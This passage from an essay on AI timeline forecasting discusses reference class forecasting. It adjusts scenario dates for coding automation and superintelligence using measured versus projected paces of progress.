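Project researchers have a better method than relying on one forecaster's ratio. It is called *reference class forecasting*, and it predicts a project's outcome from the actual outcomes of similar past projects. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested it on real projects and found that it forecast both time and cost better than earned value methods or simulation. Using it for AI would require a collection of old scenarios with dates and grades, but hardly any exist. Todd's review is a rough substitute, though the correction it suggests depends on which forecasters are included. The average forecaster's dates need to move earlier, while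 those of AI 2027 and the company leaders need to move later.

Because there is so little evidence on whether a measured pace lasts, a forecaster could carry forward only part of the past delay. In mid-August 2026, with a measured pace of 75%, a shift put coding automation in early May 2027 and a stretch put it in August. A pace of 87.5% from then on, halfway between the measured pace and the scenario's own, gives mid-June. That pace is also close to the 87% that the two gradings imply for the first half of 2026. For superintelligence, the shift gives early May 2028, the halfway pace about the start of August, and the stretch the start of December (all arithmetic). In November 2026, METR's evidence from Anthropic suggested that AI research had become faster than any of these calculations assumed.
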